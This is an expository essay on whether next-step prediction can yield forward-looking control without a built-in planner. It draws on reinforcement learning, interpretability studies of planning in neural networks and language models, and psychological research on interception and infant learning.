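# Whether control that looks ahead can emerge from next-step prediction without a built-in planner

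## What would it mean to act with the future in view but without a planner?

Next-step prediction trains a system to predict the next element of a sequence from the elements before it. The element can be a token (a word or a piece of one), an observation, or a state of the surrounding world. Large language models get most of their training this way, and so do many robots that learn by copying people. The training target is always just one step ahead, but much useful behaviour depends on what happens many steps later. A chess move has to leave the player well placed ten moves later, and someone walking home has to take the right turn long before they can see the house.

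The standard way to engineer such behaviour is to build in a planner, a routine that generates candidate futures, compares them and picks an action. The question is whether training on the next step alone can also produce control that looks ahead, and whether the process inside the resulting system should be called planning. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology have all worked on parts of this question, often using different words for the same thing, so it helps to define the terms with one small example.

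### Four agents at a fork

In a thought experiment, an agent (an animal or a program) stands at the junction of a T-shaped corridor. Both arms are three steps long, but the left ends in food and the right in a bare wall. Neither arm contains anything before the last step, and the agent can't turn back, so its first move determines whether it eats three steps later. Four different agents start at the junction, and all go left.

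One acts from habit. It has gone left many times before, and the sight of the junction now triggers the move. It stores a link between a situation and an action, and the link includes nothing about food. A policy is any rule, learned or given, by which an agent picks its next action, and this habit is about as simple as a policy can be.

Another stores long-run values. For every action a in every state s it keeps a single number, the total reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

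Q(s, a) = expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward from the action itself, R₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the food is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going left is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and going right is worth 0, so the agent goes left. It learned these values by trial and error. After each move, it compared the value it had expected with the sum of the reward it got and the value of the place it reached, then moved the stored value slightly towards that sum.

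The imitator was trained, without reward, on records of many walkers who reached the food. It learned to predict each walker's next move from the walk so far. At the junction it predicts "left" and goes left. Machine-learning researchers call this behavioural cloning. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it as turning policy learning into ordinary supervised learning, with the expert's actions as the answers to predict.

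The simulator is the only one of the four agents with a planner. It has a transition model, a learned mapping from a state and an action to the next state. It feeds in "junction, left", gets back the first square of the left arm, then feeds that square in, repeating this until it reaches the end. A simulated future made by applying the model repeatedly to its own outputs is called a rollout. The agent makes one rollout per arm, finds food only at the end of the left arm, and goes left. Its horizon, the number of steps ahead that its choice takes into account, is three. With a horizon of two, the arms would look identical and it would have to guess.

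Two of these designs have names in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. In model-free learning, an agent learns action values or a policy directly from reward, as the value agent does. In model-based learning, it learns a transition model and uses it to compute choices, as the simulator does. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, match the two to psychology's old distinction between habitual and goal-directed action. They give the example of a person who has moved house and can work out a new route from the office, but may still take the turn to the old address when deep in conversation.

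*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to equating model-free learning with habit, because model-free learning depends entirely on how rewarding past outcomes were, whereas a habit is supposed to be indifferent to outcomes. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* likewise treats the tendency to repeat an action as depending on how often it was done, not on its value. The example therefore separates the habit agent from the value agent. If the left arm's food slowly shrank over many walks, the value agent's number for "left" would shrink too, while the habit of going left would keep getting stronger.

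### Moving the food

A change in the maze can help tell the four agents apart, since they all go left in the original one. Suppose the food is now at the end of the right arm, and someone carries the agent there to see it, so that it learns the new location without walking there from the junction. (Without some information about the change, no agent could do better than chance.) Back at the junction, the simulator updates one entry in its model, reruns its rollouts and goes right on the first try. The habit agent and the value agent still go left. The value agent's 0.81 is a single number that doesn't record which food it came from, so the agent has to walk the maze again, perhaps many times, before the number changes.

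Blocking a corridor affects the value agent and the simulator in the same way that moving the food does. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, use these two manipulations, a change in reward and a change in what leads where, to sort learning algorithms. They stress that the predicted difference is one of kind, not of learning speed, because a model-based agent can be right with no further practice while a standard model-free agent can't.

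Animals seem to combine the two approaches. In experiments reviewed by Drummond and Niv, rats learn to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make them ill after they eat it. When the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers food, those with moderate training press much less, while those with extensive training keep pressing. Another experiment more closely resembles the fork. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. Drummond and Niv suggest that simulating forward is accurate close to the outcome but takes more computation and becomes unreliable further away, so the brain relies on stored values for the distant action. If so, a single rat could behave like the value agent at the junction and like the simulator one step from the food.

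There is also some direct evidence that animals simulate possible futures. Rodents and people who are unsure at a junction often stop and look back and forth between the paths. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* describes the accompanying activity in the hippocampus, where cells that each respond to a particular location fire in sequence along places the animal might go next. This looks a lot like a rollout, but on its own it doesn't establish that the animal compares the paths and acts on the comparison.

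### Planning before acting, or while acting

"Without a planner" is ambiguous because planning can happen at different times. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses a learned model to search through possible continuations before each move. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies this as decision-time planning, in which the agent uses its model to improve what it is about to do. In background planning, the agent uses a model to improve itself when it is not interacting with the real environment.

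At the fork, a value agent with a transition model could rehearse imaginary walks overnight and update its stored numbers as it goes. In the morning it acts from the table, with no rollout. If it saw the moved food the evening before, it will still go right on the first try, because enough offline rehearsal can replace the computation that a simulator does on the spot. The test with the moved food therefore distinguishes a simulator from the plain value agent but not from this one. Butz, Sigaud and colleagues (2007), in *Anticipations, Brains, Individual and Social Behavior*, noted that an observer often can't tell earlier offline simulation from planning in the moment by behaviour alone.

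The imitator has no built-in planner, because its designers gave it no search routine for training or for acting. But the walkers it learned from may have planned their routes. If they did, the recorded moves are products of planning, and the imitator may reproduce those moves without acquiring anything like the process that produced them.

### What the imitator has to learn

The imitator was trained only to predict the next step. The question is what it must have learned in order to turn correctly, and whether it would still turn correctly if the food moved.

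The answer depends heavily on the records. If every walk took place in the same maze with the food on the left, the imitator can predict the data perfectly by learning only to go left at the junction, and nothing in the training pushes it to learn more. The result is the habit agent with a habit copied from the records, and it will fail when the food moves. Even a good average score can mislead. A successful walk consists of the moves left, left, left, so a system that just repeats the previous move gets two out of three right but has no basis for choosing the first, which is the only one that matters.

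If the food's position instead varies from walk to walk and is visible from the junction, the walkers' first move depends on it, and a predictor that ignores it will get many first moves wrong. When a sequence comes from someone acting to bring about a later outcome, the next step carries information about that outcome, and an accurate predictor has to pick it up. This is the main reason to expect any foresight from next-step prediction.

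A predictor can learn to choose the correct arm of a maze using a simple rule. In a straight T, "go towards the side with the food" is enough. That rule fails only if the arms bend and cross, so that the left arm leads to food on the right. In such mazes, the predictor needs to trace a route forwards from the junction or backwards from the food, or do something equivalent, such as recalling a similar maze. Each simpler rule fits the records of easier mazes perfectly, so low training error doesn't show which rule the system has learned.

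In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token of the solution path on 100,000 solved mazes. In mazes they had not seen, the networks produced the entire shortest path correctly 100% of the time on 5×5 grids, 45.2% on 10×10 grids and 18.8% on 30×30 grids. Networks of the same size trained to predict several steps at once reached 93.8% on the largest grids, so neither the data nor the size of the network explains the failure. The one-step objective was a large part of the cause, at least for small networks trained from scratch. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports similar trouble on an abstract version of the fork, a graph with several arms, where next-token training tends to learn local shortcuts.

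Imitators can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. De Haan and colleagues found that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse, because some of the extra inputs predict the expert's action without causing it. In a well-known example, a driving system receives its own speed as an input and learns that a stopped car stays stopped. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each such case has so far needed either its own fix or resource-intensive consultation with the expert during operation, and the problem remains open.

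### Three claims of increasing strength

When people disagree about whether a system "looks ahead", they are often defending different claims. It is worth keeping three of them apart.

The weak claim is that the system's behaviour suits later outcomes. Movement researchers call this prospective control, a term that covers any choice of present actions that fits what happens several steps later, whether or not the agent forecasts anything. The middle claim is that the system also represents later outcomes internally, and that those representations influence what it does now. From here on, "look-ahead" means such a representation of a later step. The strong claim is that the system generates alternatives, evaluates where they lead and acts on the result. This is planning in the full sense, although the formal criteria differ in detail.

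| Agent | Weak: behaviour suits later outcomes | Middle: later outcomes represented and used | Strong: alternatives generated and compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habit | Yes, while the food stays put | No | No |
| Stored values | Yes, but slow to adjust | Only as an amount | No |
| Imitator | Depends on the records | Open | Open |
| Simulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The value agent's row is the debatable one. Butz and colleagues count stored values as a form of anticipation, "payoff anticipation", and distinguish it both from anticipating states and from reactive programs that only look clever. That seems right, because 0.81 is about the future but gives only how much payoff is coming, not what or where. The agent does compare 0.81 with 0, but both are stored numbers. It falls short of the strong claim because it never generates the futures behind them.

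Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Behaviour is enough for the weak claim, preferably tested after the food has been moved. The middle claim requires looking inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activations, and it can show whether that information is present. Showing whether the network uses the information takes a causal intervention, which changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

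In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran nearly all of this test on a real network, though one that learned from reward rather than imitation. During training, the food, a piece of cheese, was always in the top-right corner region of the maze. The researchers then put it elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the old corner split at some square. The network went to the cheese in roughly 71% of these mazes and headed for the corner in others. It therefore often still turned correctly when the food moved, and the distance to the cheese helped to predict when it would.

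The researchers identified eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's location. When they replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network towards a spot with no cheese.

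That is good evidence that the network represents a goal and uses it. It's weaker evidence for the middle claim, because the cheese's position is already visible in the input and isn't a later step of the walk. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) provides similarly limited evidence. Its networks form an internal map of which squares connect, and their behaviour changes when researchers edit that map. A planner could use such a map, but so could a network that follows a good rule of thumb.

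The strong claim requires still more. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier definitions of planning assumed an explicit world model, which would exclude any network without one before anyone examined it. They ask instead whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The simulator at the fork does all three by design. To show that the imitator does too, someone would have to find representations of both arms inside it, and some evidence that it turned because of the food at the end of one of them.

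## What counts as planning, and what is only prediction?

The older definitions tie planning to an explicit model of the world. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a strict version, in which a planner receives the full model, including how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and how much reward follows. It then returns the sequence of actions with the highest expected discounted reward. An agent that has to discover the model by acting is doing reinforcement learning instead. By that standard MuZero doesn't plan, because it learns its model from experience.

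The usual definition in reinforcement learning is less strict. As Bush and colleagues summarise it, an agent plans if it uses an explicit world model, supplied or learned, to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. A broader definition counts any computation that takes a model and produces or improves a policy. Under that definition, the agent that rehearses imaginary walks overnight and acts from its stored values in the morning also plans.

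Researchers who study networks with no separate world model have had to redefine planning, and they don't all define it the same way.

### Definitions that don't need a separate model

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts under their influence. The only real difference from the usual definition is that the agent may predict those consequences by any method. They also deliberately exclude background planning, so the agent that rehearses overnight doesn't qualify.

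The evaluation condition is the hardest to test. Researchers can use a probe to look for future actions and an intervention to check whether they matter, but no standard measurement shows that a network has evaluated a plan. In their own study of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Bush and colleagues relied for this condition on examples in which the represented route turned out to be blocked and then changed.

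*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning for language models by two conditions. Forward planning means that the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to produce it more than one token later. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the later word. The paper's simplest example is the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so a model that has already selected that word should write "an" before it rather than "a".

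Many representations of later words meet only the first condition. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But anyone could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital. Hanna and Ameisen don't count this as planning unless the "Austin" representation helped to produce "is".

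Two other groups use similar pairs of conditions, but with differences that affect what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) counts planning as successful only if the intermediate words make the target word more likely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) suppresses the early representation and requires that the next token change, that at least one token between it and the target change, and that the target disappear. This test is stricter in one way, because a plan that affects only the fifth word from now fails at the current position. It's looser in another, because any change to the intermediate words counts, even if the original words weren't setting up the target.

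These choices can produce opposite conclusions. Two groups tested Qwen-3 language models on rhyming couplets. Maar and colleagues checked whether a model could still fill in the missing rhyme word when it saw only the second line, and they reported successful backward planning in every model. Hanna and Ameisen switched the target rhyme and checked whether the new line suited the new rhyme better than the old line did. They found little sign of planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their test is harder to pass, because a line can lead naturally to its last word for many reasons.

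### Why reading out a later token isn't enough

A probe, a classifier trained on a network's activations, may predict a word ten tokens before it appears even if the network has not yet chosen that word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate this with a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just produced 4, a probe could correctly predict that 12 will come four steps later, although the network needs only a rule for adding two to the last number. The probe has learned from its own training data that an activation encoding 4 goes with a later 12, and the network itself may not represent 12 at all.

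A probe can also recover information that the network never uses, because activations carry over a good deal of material from earlier in the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, point out that if a model attends strongly to the rhyme word while processing the line break after it, the activations at the line break will contain information about the rhyme even if no later computation reads it from there. They therefore distinguish "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can read, from "causally active" ones, which change the output when replaced.

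These results show that probes can find information about a coming word even when the model makes little use of it. On ordinary text, probes aimed eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each of three families, so the signal was specific to the task. But replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme in any model except Gemma-3-27B. The others kept drawing on the first line's rhyme word.

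Dong and colleagues had treated successful probing as evidence that language models plan their responses. Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check on this claim by giving several models the first sentence of a short story and asking for one more sentence introducing a new animal. A small probe on the last token of the prompt could often predict which of four common animals the model would introduce. For Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer.

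They then replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the choice of animal was stored at that token, the second animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and usually the animal didn't change. The sentences also gave little sign of preparation. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

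The models may still have been planning for a particular animal. The substitution covered only one position, and the network could still draw on the rest of the original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also accept that several features might act together, in which case an intervention would have to change all of them. But the experiment does show that an accurate probe is not enough to establish a plan, since the probe scored well on information that had little influence on the outcome.

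### What an intervention adds, and what it leaves open

Hanna and Ameisen substituted activations from another run, a method called activation patching. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to show that a chess network's choice of move depends on activations at the square where a piece will land on a later turn, a dependence that a probe alone couldn't have shown.

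It's still easy to read too much into a successful intervention, partly because the activation may stand for something broader than the later step. In an example from Maar and colleagues, a model had ended a line about soaring with "where true joy will sing". After they pushed it towards rhymes in "-ight", the line ended "bathed in a golden light". The earlier words changed along with the last one, as they would if the model planned backward from the rhyme. They would also have changed if the push had made the model write about sunlight, since a change of topic can affect the early words and the final word separately. Maar and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging over 85 first lines for each family of rhymes, which should cancel out much of any single topic, though perhaps not all.

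Interventions can also damage the network. Nainani and colleagues describe a programming task in which they suppressed features that pointed to the later word "for". The word disappeared, as their definition requires, but the resulting code wouldn't run. The prompt also contained "for", so the features might have concerned that earlier occurrence. They label such cases "can't say" and exclude them from their counts. This seems right, but it means their totals cover only the cases clear enough to judge.

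A network can also look ahead without acting on what it represents. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which learned priors override look-ahead. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the move would sometimes predict the wrong move.

Finally, intervening on one represented future does not show whether the network represented others. Jenner and colleagues followed a single best line of play, and they claim that the network looks ahead, not that it compares several lines. If planning is defined as requiring alternatives, showing it would take further evidence.

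### Four hard cases

The definitions are easier to compare on cases where the mechanism is known, so the table applies three of them to a chess opening book, the stored value table from the fork, a language model that selects a rhyme word early without comparing it with others, and the kind of tree search that chess programs use.

| Case | Uses an explicit model to choose | Forms plans, evaluates them, acts on them | Represents a later step and prepares for it |
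| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening book | No | No | No, if each position has its own entry; arguable if the book stores whole openings |
| Stored value table | No | No | No |
| Early rhyme word, no alternatives | No | No, because nothing evaluates it | Yes |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes, though partly by way of the board |

A chess opening book lists good replies to familiar positions. A program that plays from it looks up the position and makes the listed move. The move may be part of a deep plan, but the people who compiled the book did the planning. The program does not generate or check the moves that might follow.

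If Hanna and Ameisen's conditions are applied to a chess book, which they didn't intend, the answer depends on how the book stores its moves. If each position has its own entry, deleting the entry for move three doesn't change move two, so there is no backward planning. A book could instead file whole openings under their names. In the Ruy Lopez, White brings out a knight on move two and a bishop on move three, while in the King's Gambit, White pushes a pawn on move two. Switching the name inside the program from the Ruy Lopez to the King's Gambit therefore changes both the bishop move and the knight move that sets it up, which appears to meet both conditions. But the name seems to stand for the whole sequence of moves, not for the bishop move in particular, so the two conditions work only if researchers can establish what a representation is about. In a language model, this is often the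 difficult part.

The value table is simpler. It contains no model and forms no sequences, and a number like 0.81 doesn't identify any particular later step. It counts as planning only under the broad usage, and then only if someone filled the table by rehearsing with a model. The one exception is a definition from the neuroscientists Mattar and Lengyel, on which planning is selecting actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". A value table does exactly that. Bush and colleagues quote this definition and call it very similar to their own, but the two are less alike than they suggest, because theirs also requires forming a sequence of actions.

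The definitions differ most clearly on whether choosing a rhyme word in advance counts as planning. A model that selects "rabbit" at the end of the first line, and then writes a second line that ends with that word, meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It fails the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, because it never checks where "rabbit" would lead. The model could have picked the word by association, as people do when a rhyme simply comes to them, so the choice alone doesn't show that it made such a check.

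The philosopher Andy Clark accepts an account of planning in which one imagines a future goal as already actual and then infers the intermediate states that lead to it. A model that chooses a rhyme word and then writes a line leading to it fits this account. Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, objects that the account doesn't match research on how people plan, which has found that the goal state they form at the start is accurate only in particular circumstances. If so, human planners often have to revise the goal as they go, and a model that could never drop "rabbit" as its rhyme would lack a normal part of planning.

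Tree search should meet every definition of planning, and it does, provided that Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition allows effects that run through the board. Many programs discard their search after each move and start again, so the third move a program found in its first search doesn't directly cause the third move it plays. It influences the first move, which leads to a position where a new search may find the same third move. In a language model, the text written so far can play the same role as the board.

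The explicit-model definition and Bush and colleagues' definition classify these four cases the same way. They differ on networks like the Sokoban player, which may predict consequences without a separate model.

### Must a planner compare alternatives?

Someone reciting a memorised poem knows the rhyme before reaching it, and may adjust their rhythm and breathing to suit, but isn't planning the poem. This is the best reason to think that planning requires considering alternatives. If a system represents only one future, that future may have come from habit or memory, and the system may be heading there for reasons unrelated to how good that future is. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching among alternatives. A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a network can represent one that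 drives its behaviour. "Search" is the further process of generating several plans, which may be partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

They found the first in their Sokoban network but not the second, and marked that negative finding as low-confidence. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined the same network's weights and found connections through which a stronger candidate route suppresses a weaker one. Failing to find alternatives in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none. The requirement is at least testable, and game networks may often meet it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that a chess network considers several possible sequences of moves, though how far it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

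The opposing view is that planning comes in degrees and no sharp line separates it from prediction. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) treats planning and learning algorithms as different answers to the same design choices. Maar and colleagues make a similar case from human speech, noting that people are poor planners in general but still plan the words they are about to say. Kambhampati and colleagues have argued that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token can't do principled reasoning. Maar and colleagues accept that this argument extends to planning inside the network, but reply that it leaves room for simpler, heuristic planning, and that writing a rhyming line takes little planning.

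Gradualists can also draw an argument from neuroscience. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that in familiar environments, cortical activity evaluates many possible futures in parallel as it settles into a sequence of actions that fits the current goals and constraints. In this account, the circuit doesn't finish one plan and set it aside before starting the next. If this process counts as comparing alternatives, the comparison is spread over time and over many partly formed plans, and it's hard to say how many there were.

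Treating every criterion for planning as a matter of degree makes the category too broad, because almost anything then plans a little. A value table reflects rewards far in the future, and an opening book contains moves that suit positions ten moves ahead. The horizon, the number of candidates and the accuracy of the predictions clearly vary by degree. But whether evaluating consequences can change the choice seems more like a threshold, even if there are borderline cases.

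That threshold also includes a weaker form of the requirement for alternatives. Evaluating a plan serves no purpose if the result can never lead to a different one, so an agent that meets the conditions of Bush and colleagues must be able to abandon one plan for another. It needn't hold both at once. A Sokoban player that represents a route, finds it blocked and forms a second route has compared two alternatives, one after the other. From here on, "planning" without qualification means meeting the three conditions of Bush and colleagues. The model that settles on "rabbit" and never reconsiders looks ahead effectively, but it would count as planning only if it could reject "rabbit" because of what that choice leads to.

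## How can a moving body act ahead of events without searching over futures?

People can catch a moving target by following a rule about what they see now, without forming or evaluating any plan, even though they must head for a place the target hasn't reached yet. The idea that such rules exist comes from ecological psychology, a school that James Gibson founded to study how animals use information in their surroundings to act.

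*Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* describes the problem that interested Gibson. A goal lies in the future, so it can't cause the actions that lead up to it. The usual solution is to suppose that the animal carries an internal description of the goal, which causes the actions instead. Gibson instead proposed that the light reaching a moving eye already contains information about what is coming. As someone walks forward, the scene appears to stream outwards from the point they are heading towards. To reach a door, they only have to keep that point inside the door's outline.

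The psychologist David Lee worked out a similar case for timing. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* gives his example of a driver following a car that suddenly brakes. Lee realised that the driver can tell how soon they will collide from the growth of the car's image, without knowing the car's distance or the speed at which the gap is closing. A car of width W at distance D fills a visual angle of about W/D. If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of Wv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives D/v, the time left until contact at the current closing speed. So if the image is two degrees wide and growing by half a degree per second, contact is four seconds away. This ratio, which Lee called tau, predicts the time of contact only if the closing speed stays the same.

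*Development of Visual Motion Perception for Prospective Control* traces the term "prospective control" to Lee and to Claes von Hofsten, who studied infants. Researchers on catching often use it narrowly. *Prospective Control in Catching* (Ledouit, Casanova and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with predictive control, in which the catcher estimates where and when contact will happen and organises the movement around that estimate. In prospective control, the catcher continuously uses information about what to do now to ensure contact, and may never know where or when it will happen. The broader sense introduced earlier covers both, since it requires only that present actions suit later outcomes.

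### Meeting a target by holding its direction still

Suppose a ball is rolling east at 0.6 metres per second, and a walker starts 8 metres due south of it. She walks at 1 metre per second, at an angle that carries her east at 0.6 metres per second and north at 0.8. Because she moves east as fast as the ball, it stays due north of her while the gap shrinks by 0.8 metres every second. They meet after 10 seconds, 6 metres east of where the ball started.

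A target's bearing is its direction measured against something fixed, such as north. If the bearing stays constant and the distance keeps shrinking, the line between walker and target gets shorter without turning until they meet. The walker only has to notice when the ball drifts away from due north and turn the way it is drifting until the drift stops. She doesn't have to work out the 10 seconds or the 6 metres.

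Zhao and Warren (2017), in *Intercepting a moving target*, describe a steering law of this kind, which Fajen and Warren had shown was enough to account for how people walk to moving targets. If φ is the walker's heading, ψ the target's bearing and d its distance, with both angles measured in the same direction, the law amounts to:

φ̈ = kψ̇(d + 1) − bφ̇

The left side is the change in the walker's rate of turning. The first term on the right turns her towards the target's drift. It includes the distance because the same sideways motion produces a smaller change of angle when the target is far away. The second term damps the turn so that she doesn't swing back and forth. k and b are constants, and the law uses only the current values of its variables.

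The rule is reactive because it corrects a present error, but it produces prospective control because each turn helps the walker meet the ball, perhaps ten seconds later. The foresight comes from which error she corrects. If she always headed straight for the ball, she would also correct a present error, but she would curve round behind the ball and take 12.5 seconds to catch it. According to *Timing of steering actions in locomotor interception of targets following curving trajectories*, experiments have ruled out this "pure pursuit" strategy for people moving in structured surroundings.

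Zhao and Warren list dragonflies, fish and bats among the animals whose paths fit the constant-bearing strategy. A related rule works for a fielder running to catch a high ball. *Locomotor Interception of a Moving Target* (Zhao, 2015) discusses this case in detail. If the ball's image is rising faster and faster, the fielder should accelerate backwards, and if its rise is slowing, the fielder should accelerate forwards. Keeping the image's upward speed roughly constant brings the fielder to the right place in time. People can't accurately judge the ball's distance or speed from 30 metres, which makes the landing point hard to calculate, and even skilled players can't predict where such balls will land.

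It's less certain which angle walkers hold steady. They may instead keep a constant angle between the target and their heading, which also leads to contact. *People learn a two-stage control for faster locomotor interception* found that this second rule fitted people's initial steering better than constant bearing did, and that they developed a two-stage strategy with practice. *Reversals in Movement Direction in Locomotor Interception of Uniformly Moving Targets* notes that a nearly constant angle is only circumstantial evidence that the walker is trying to hold it constant, since it could have become steady for another reason. Both rules, however, use only current information, and neither involves generating or comparing possible futures.

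### What happens when the target disappears

Zhao and Warren call control by current visual information "on-line" and control by an internal representation of the world "model-based". Both could produce the same good path if the walker's internal model of the target's motion is accurate, so Zhao and Warren tried to distinguish the two by degrading or removing the target partway through the walk.

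Ten volunteers wore headsets and walked freely through a virtual environment to intercept a green bar, which moved at 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 metres per second. The bar was fully visible for 2.5 seconds, then passed behind an invisible screen for the remaining 3.6 to 4.2 seconds. The screen left the bar clear, blurred it to one of four degrees, or hid it completely. Each volunteer completed eight trials for every combination of speed and visibility, 144 in all.

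If people were relying on a model that persisted without sight of the target, they should have kept steering appropriately after it vanished. Blur would hardly have mattered if the model was very good. If it was mediocre, errors would have grown with blur until the model became a better guide than the view, then levelled off. If blurred views were corrupting the model, people should have steered better with the target completely hidden than with it blurred, because the model they had formed from the clear view would have been preserved.

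For the two faster targets, people fell further short as the blur increased, and the error jumped to about a metre when the target was hidden. As long as they could see the target, even blurred, they turned more for faster ones. Once it was hidden, they stopped adjusting to its speed and walked on in roughly the same direction.

With the slowest target, people were accurate on average even when it was hidden. They had nearly finished turning before the target reached the screen, so they only had to keep walking straight. Success without vision therefore doesn't show that a walker is simulating the target with an internal model, because once she has set up a constant bearing, she can meet a steadily moving target with her eyes shut.

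The experiment is strong evidence against a model that guides walking for several seconds without visual input. It can't rule out a model that needs constant updating and fades almost at once, because such a model would produce the same errors. Zhao argues in his thesis that this kind of model is untestable and adds nothing to the explanation. Zhao and Warren prefer on-line control because it's simpler, which is a reasonable preference but not a finding. People might also do better with training, since the volunteers had only twelve practice trials and a hidden bar never came back into view to show them their mistakes.

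An earlier experiment by Diaz, Phillips and Fajen, which Zhao and Warren discuss, suggests that people can learn to anticipate to some extent. Participants used a pedal to control their speed towards a ball that usually accelerated midway, and they learned to speed up before the ball did. Constant bearing alone doesn't explain this, and the best-fitting model applied the constant-bearing rule to the ball's position half a second to a second later. But participants missed on nearly half the trials, and the experimenters concluded that they may have learned when to change speed, without an accurate model of how the ball moves.

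### The case for prediction in fast strikes

A walker has several seconds to correct a mistake, but someone hitting a ball may have less than one. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* argues that nobody can intercept a moving object purely by reacting to it, because the object keeps moving while signals travel through the eyes, nerves and muscles. The brain therefore has to extrapolate, but it can't rely on prediction alone because the target can change course. Ledouit and colleagues, who favour prospective control, accept that prediction can govern short, explosive movements.

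Ledouit and colleagues don't accept it for longer ones, and their experiments support this. Participants slid a stylus along a line to intercept virtual balls that took 1.0 or 1.6 seconds to arrive. Their hand movements differed when balls reached the same place after the same time but from different directions. If people had been aiming at a correctly predicted place and time, the movements should have been the same. People might have misjudged where balls on some paths would cross the line, but the effect remained when the researchers curved the paths slightly to correct for this.

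Jang (2026), in *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks*, tested fifteen college baseball players on a faster task. They tapped a dot that crossed 40 centimetres of touchscreen in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, while Jang hid the first third of its path, the last third, both or neither. The players timed their taps equally well in all four conditions, but their spatial accuracy fell when they couldn't see the first third and was especially poor when they could see only the middle. Jang concludes that the players combine an internal timing model and early planning with later correction. The timing result is not decisive, because the dot moved at only three speeds and each player's 120 trials gave enough practice to learn a suitable delay for each speed.

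In *Catching What We Can't See*, Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012) hid simulated fly balls for longer, between 750 and 1,250 milliseconds, before they landed. They suggest that short-term memory of the ball's motion and implicit knowledge of the environment help fill in the missing part of the path.

Even when people do predict in these tasks, the prediction is much simpler than planning. A batter who looks ahead by extrapolating the ball's path and swinging at a point along it has to predict only that one path. The batter doesn't need to generate several possible swings, work out where each would send the ball, and pick the best.

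### Infants predict before they can use the prediction

Steering rules apply to a walker who can already turn when she wants to. Young infants still have to learn what effects their movements have. They could learn this by next-step prediction, which would give them a transition model. To act on a goal, however, an infant has to use the model in reverse, starting from a desired outcome and finding the movement that produces it.

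Children seem to be able to predict the sensory outcomes of movements before they can work out which movement would bring about a desired outcome, according to *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey of research on infants and robots. Much of the evidence comes from experiments reviewed in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019). In one, infants of six and eight months learned that moving their eyes made a picture appear, and they began to anticipate the picture.

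In another experiment, looking left produced one sound and looking right produced a different one. The experimenters then played a sound first and watched which way the infants looked. Twelve-month-olds moved their eyes faster in the direction that had produced the sound, but seven-month-olds didn't. The younger infants' pupils did widen more when they looked in the direction that didn't match the sound, so they apparently knew which sound belonged to which movement, but the sound didn't yet help them select the movement.

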